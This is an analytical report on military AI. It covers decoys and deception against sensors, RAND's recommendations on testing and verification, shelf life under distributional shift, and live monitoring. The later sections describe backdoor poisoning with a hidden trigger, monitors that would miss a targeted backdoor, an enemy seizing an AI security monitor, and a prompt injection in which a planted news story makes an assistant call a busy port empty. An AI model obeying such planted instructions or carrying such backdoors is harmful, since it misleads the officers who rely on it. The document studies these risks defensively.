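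### RAND's argument that AI favors the hider

The table also shows why hiding and decoys need to be considered together. A rule that catches almost every hidden object lets a decoy succeed by fooling a single sensor. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, but they recognized that enough false alarms could exhaust the analysts or force them to ignore the AI. They saw one advantage for the defender, which is that an exposed decoy, unlike an object that stays hidden, gives the analyst an example for retraining the AI.

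Other RAND researchers had already taken deception more seriously. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) challenged the common belief that better information technology must help those who search. AI can learn to generate convincing fakes, including the sensor signatures of military targets. It could also arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment into scenes that neither people nor software can interpret. They called systems that plan such scenes "fog of war machines."

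Geist and Blumenthal think the hider has an advantage in data. An army knows where its own forces are and can study them in detail, while its opponent has only partial and possibly false observations. The army can also add fake features to its real signals so that the opponent never gets a clean example of them. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception takes resources away from fighting and can backfire if the enemy sees through it, but they offer no experiment showing that AI changes this balance.

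They also regard sensor fusion as a weakness that deceivers can exploit. Fusion programs depend on assumptions and approximations, and some analysts argue that the usual methods can go wrong even with good data. This conflicts with the 2022 study less than it seems to, because fusion can defeat a trick aimed at one sensor and still fail against false signals that agree across several.

Geist returned to the subject in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report by seven researchers. It examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and cyber defense. The researchers suggest that the US military look for ways to use AI for mass and deception, among other things.

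ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that RAND's researchers expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken. Their stronger reason is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyze information it does not have. They also argue that fusing data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. This reason is weaker because a program can often find a good approximate answer without solving the hardest cases.

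Decoys also fit their argument for quantity. They use Lanchester's square law, which measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Suppose that 300 advanced jets, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, meet 950 drones:

jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

Without decoys, it takes 900 drones to match the jets. If every drone had an indistinguishable decoy beside it, the jets would waste half their shots, their effectiveness would drop from 9 to 4.5, and about 640 real drones would be enough. The decoys would save money only if 640 of them cost less than the 260 drones they replace.

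The RAND researchers expect leaders to keep setting objectives and local units to keep deciding how to meet them, because each level knows things the other does not. They think AI could help cyber defenders by producing code with fewer flaws, but an enemy who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. The 2022 experiments left out a similar danger.

### Decoys in use

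The war in Ukraine shows how decoys can wear down a defense. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that Russia has sent unarmed drones along with armed ones since 2024, and cites media reports that the unarmed drones made up half of the swarms. A special lens makes a cheap foam or wooden drone look like an armed one on radar. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. A defender who uses one of Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drones instead spends a quarter as much as the attacker.

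Russia uses inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defense systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) says the Chinese deliveries are growing. Russian troops have also placed mannequins in false firing positions to distract drones with machine vision, according to UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026).

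It is less clear how often such decoys fool the software as well as its users. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result." Maurin expects a new decoy may work at first, but software trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. That agrees with RAND's point about retraining, as long as the sensor can record a difference between the fake and the real object.

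Armies also combine decoys with concealment. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes how Russian forces have placed dummy weapons in plain view near better-hidden real ones. The decoy draws attention and may use up a drone's munition, so the real weapon can survive even if its camouflage is imperfect. RAND's 2022 experiments did not measure this effect because they tested each hidden object without decoys.

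China's military is preparing to deceive several sensors at once. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that its troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. In a war with China, the US could not assume that a second sensor would expose a trick that had fooled the first.

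## What RAND recommends on testing and verification

In 2019, Tarraf and colleagues judged that testing and verification was "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, both in DoD and across the field as a whole. Staff at the military's research agencies and laboratories agreed that the problem was critical, but they had no solution and could not predict which line of research would produce one.

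Engineers usually check safety-critical control systems, such as autopilots, by mathematical proof or extensive simulation. A proof can show that a system stays within safe limits for every input of a given kind, but proofs rarely scale to large systems. For a neural network that reads 10,000-pixel images, just nudging each pixel up or down gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Proof methods handle whole groups of inputs at once, but for a large network the calculation tends to take too long or become too coarse to prove anything useful. Faster computers would help with that, but proving that the network recognizes missile launchers also requires a mathematical definition of a missile launcher, which more computing power would not supply.

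Simulation scales better than proof, but no theory justifies confidence in the result. If a detector makes no errors in 10,000 simulated engagements, its error rate in the simulator is very probably below 0.03 percent. Its error rate in a real engagement depends on how closely the simulator resembles the war, and nobody knows how to measure that. Proofs and simulations also cover only what somebody thought to represent in them, so neither will show how dust on the lens affects the detector if nobody modeled the dust.

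Machine learning requires engineers to check the training data as well as the model, and Tarraf and colleagues admit that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve. They also caution against treating this work as ordinary software testing, as some of their interviewees did. The code that runs a launcher detector can be free of bugs even if the network has learned to recognize roads rather than launchers.

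### Live monitoring as a substitute

Several industry experts suggested to RAND that a practical alternative is to put the system into service, monitor it in real time and step in when something goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues point out that this works only if somebody can detect the fault early enough, the consequences are manageable, and the operators can take the system offline. A film recommendation company usually meets all three conditions.

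An air defense battery may not be able to rely on a monitor that watches its software for faults and shuts it down. Suppose a missile flies at one kilometer a second and the radar detects it 40 kilometers away, which gives the crew 40 seconds. If the software mistakes the missile for a friendly aircraft and the monitor takes 25 seconds to notice, the crew has 15 seconds left to launch an interceptor and hit the missile. If the software makes the opposite mistake and fires on an airliner, the fault may not be clear until the airliner has been shot down. Switching the battery off during an attack also exposes whatever it was protecting, and an enemy who knew that an alarm from the monitor would shut the battery down could try to trigger one.

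In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the Air Force discusses backdoor attacks, in which an enemy poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular mark on a roof. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, but monitoring can still help. For backdoors meant to degrade a model's overall performance, the committee recommends a monitor to detect the decline and a simulated backdoor attack to test the monitor. Such a monitor would be much less likely to detect a backdoor that only hides one launcher.

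### The 2019 recommendations

Two of the 11 recommendations by Tarraf and colleagues concern testing. In recommendation S-2, they call on DoD to advance the science and practice of testing and verification in close partnership with industry and academia. The JAIC would coordinate the work and set guidelines within DoD, military research agencies would develop the theory, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop national standards.

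Under T-5, every funded AI effort would include a budget for testing and verification, including any infrastructure critical to the tests. Tarraf and colleagues call this a "forcing function," because developers who have to budget for testing at the start are less likely to treat it as an afterthought. They consider it relatively simple to implement, but they set no minimum, so a token budget would satisfy it. T-5 also depends on progress under S-2, since developers can't spend the budget on testing methods that don't exist yet.

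RAND writes that the theory would ideally come first. But organizations were already deploying AI, so RAND accepts best practices and guidelines as a stopgap while the science matures. That compromise is reasonable for personnel software but much less reassuring for a weapon, because guidelines cannot provide the assurance that RAND says is missing.

Retraining makes testing and verification harder. Tarraf and colleagues note that a fielded system may need retraining every few days or even every few hours to maintain its performance. Retraining changes the weights, so last week's test was run on a different model from the one in service today.

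### Why a passed test expires

A test result can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Steier and colleagues found that datasets for detecting network intrusions and identifying malware both suffer from distributional shift, and they recommend that users of any AI-based cybersecurity system measure how quickly it loses performance. Their main tool is a dataset segmentation test. In its simplest form, developers divide the data by date, train a model on an early segment and test it on later ones. They can then use the resulting decay rate to estimate the system's shelf life, which is how long it can be used before it needs complete retraining.

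Suppose that a detector trained on January's traffic catches 96 percent of the intrusions in other January traffic, 93 percent in February's and 90 percent in March's. It is losing three points a month. If the base can tolerate nothing below 84 percent, the shelf life is

(96 − 84) / 3 = 4 months.

This example uses the share of intrusions caught because overall accuracy would be misleading. If one connection in 1,000 is hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate.

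Steier and colleagues also recommend standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares old and new data directly. For a measurement such as the length of a connection, it takes the share of connections below each value x in the old data, F_old(x), and in the new data, F_new(x), and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 30 percent of the old connections and 55 percent of the new ones last less than a second, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap, D is 0.25. The test can give an early warning because it works before anyone knows which new connections were hostile. However, it does not show whether the shift matters. With a million connections in each sample, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant but may not affect the detector. Conversely, a hacker who learns to imitate normal traffic may barely change D.

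Work outside RAND suggests that detectors can become outdated very quickly. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) cites an analysis of five years of network traffic in which the effectiveness of intrusion detectors fell significantly within about two weeks of training. A detector can even be unfit from its first day if the test conditions differed from those in use. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that malware detectors that scored over 90 percent in the usual tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running suspicious programs safely, scored only about 20 percent on computers in everyday use. Training them on data from everyday computers raised the score to about 50 percent.

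A short shelf life also leaves developers with less data to train on, which, as Steier and colleagues explain, limits how good the system can get. If only the last three months of data are useful, 97.5 percent of a ten-year archive is useless for training. Their advice is mainly for headquarters and other large organizations with the computing power to update their systems regularly, so a unit with an unreliable data link would struggle to follow it. A decay rate measured in peacetime may also be too low for the first week of a war, when the traffic and the attackers' tools could both change suddenly.

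### Detecting an attack and patching the model

Zhang and colleagues advise DoD to start with a threat assessment for each AI system. Analysts should ask whether an enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the AI's output, what that would cost, and what countermeasures would cost the United States. An enemy gains little by fooling software that counts fuel trucks at a depot, but it might spend heavily to hide a missile launcher.

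They also want DoD to keep information about its systems from the enemy, giving priority to model parameters and training data. Their own experiment found only a small benefit from secrecy, and they accept that DoD should weigh that benefit against the drawbacks. Tarraf and colleagues, by contrast, suggested publishing some DoD data sets to attract outside researchers. DoD can do both if it publishes only data that has not been used to train any model in service.

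Researchers publish most new adversarial attacks openly, unlike cyberattacks, so DoD can learn of them as soon as its enemies do. Zhang and colleagues recommend that DoD keep a list of what each attack requires and reproduce attacks, in simulation or physically, to find out which ones matter in the field. They also recommend that it measure attack rates on its production models.

Since they expect some attacks to succeed anyway, they put great weight on reacting quickly. Their model is the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. What mattered was how fast a side recognized that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a new one. They estimate these times for AI:

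| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Highly variable: depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, and statistical alerts |
| Develop a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Deploy a software update | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the US side discovers it, because a model is easy to retrain against a specific example. This claim is too strong, since the enemy can compute a new pattern against the retrained model. Retraining does force the enemy to produce a new pattern each time, which is a real deterrent if every attempt means repainting an area the size of a football field.

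The comparison with electronic warfare is weakest on detection, because an adversarial attack that causes a false negative leaves the screen looking normal. When British bombers dropped foil strips over Hamburg in July 1943, by contrast, false echoes filled the German radar screens, and the operators could see at once that something was wrong.

Spot checks find such attacks slowly. Suppose the software marks 10,000 image tiles a day as empty, one of them contains a hidden launcher, and analysts recheck 1 percent of the tiles at random. Even if they always recognize the launcher, they will take 100 days on average to find it, and the chance that it stays hidden for a month is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. To find it within three days on average, they would have to recheck a third of the tiles, which would defeat much of the purpose of using AI. A false positive, by contrast, normally reaches an analyst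 the same day. If detection takes three months, shortening the patching step from two weeks to two days helps little.

In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise the Air Force to teach analysts the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors. If the developers had few pictures of snow, for example, analysts could recheck the snowy tiles first. Warren and colleagues also warn that analysts' skills may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, and suggest building data sets for training people as well as software. Spot checks depend on those skills, because an analyst who can no longer find a launcher unaided cannot catch the software's mistakes. They also want every organization that proposes an AI tool for this work to assess the tool's risks early.

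### DoD's testing policy since 2019

DoD has since required weapons testing to account for adversaries. Under Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation evaluates whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the office oversees have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action." This goes further than Morgan and colleagues, who left open whether a system should meet its standards while under attack. But the rule applies to weapons, so it does not cover software that only helps analysts search images, even if missing a launcher in those images could lose a battle.

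The National Academies committee warned the Air Force the same year that such testing has limits. It expects most attacks on AI to start with ordinary hacking, which RAND excluded from its 2022 experiments, and it calls strong cyber defense the first line of protection. Because testers cannot try every possible breach, the committee wants them to work closely with red teams, who play the enemy and look for weaknesses. It also calls detecting distributional shift a major challenge, because models cannot reliably identify inputs unlike anything in their training data.

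In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DoD's operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying that a review had found redundant and nonessential functions. The order did not change the directive, which the smaller office still had to carry out. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not fully behave as their developers intend.

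### Attacks on language models

The 30-day target mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and RAND's 2022 findings give little reassurance about them. To mislead a language model, an attacker may only have to put some text where the model will read it, rather than paint a huge pattern. For example, an enemy could post a fake local news story containing a hidden instruction to describe a busy port as empty, and wait for an intelligence officer's AI assistant to summarize it.

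RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), part of a security guide for organizations that use AI, treats adversarial prompts, adversarial patches and corrupted sensor signals as forms of input manipulation. Its other categories of attack include data poisoning, tampering with the model, and extracting the model or its data. The guide rates the difficulty and consequences of attacks from low to high. An attack is easy if it requires little skill and uses readily available tools, and hard if it requires deep access, for instance to the model's weights.

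These scales cover part of the threat assessment that Zhang and colleagues recommended, but they leave out whether an enemy has a reason to attack. They are also designed for general use. The most serious consequences they list include leaked personal data, broken regulations and loss of operational control, so a military user would have to add deaths and lost battles.

### Speed or testing first

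The evidence on shelf life is a good argument for approving systems quickly. If an intrusion detector loses much of its effectiveness in two weeks and approval takes six months, the detector is out of date before it enters service. Slow approval also delays patches, which leaves known weaknesses open for longer. Some failures appear only in use, because no tester imagined them, and Zhang and colleagues write that conflict is often the best stress test for a new technology.

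Tarraf (2019) argues in *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* that a single spectacular failure of a safety-critical system, comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, could destroy public support and stop the adoption of AI altogether. This reason for testing first should also appeal to people who want to move fast. Early fielding is also a poor way to learn about false negatives, since a force learns only from the failures it notices.

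The two sides are easier to reconcile for updates than for new systems. Testers could keep a permanent set of test cases covering known attacks, bad weather and unfamiliar sensors, and run every retrained model through it automatically within hours. They could reserve slow field trials for new weapons and for old models put to new uses. The military could then patch models quickly without putting unchecked ones into service. But it would need experienced testers to build the set, add each new attack and judge which changes are large enough to need a field trial, and DoD cut the number of such testers in 2025.
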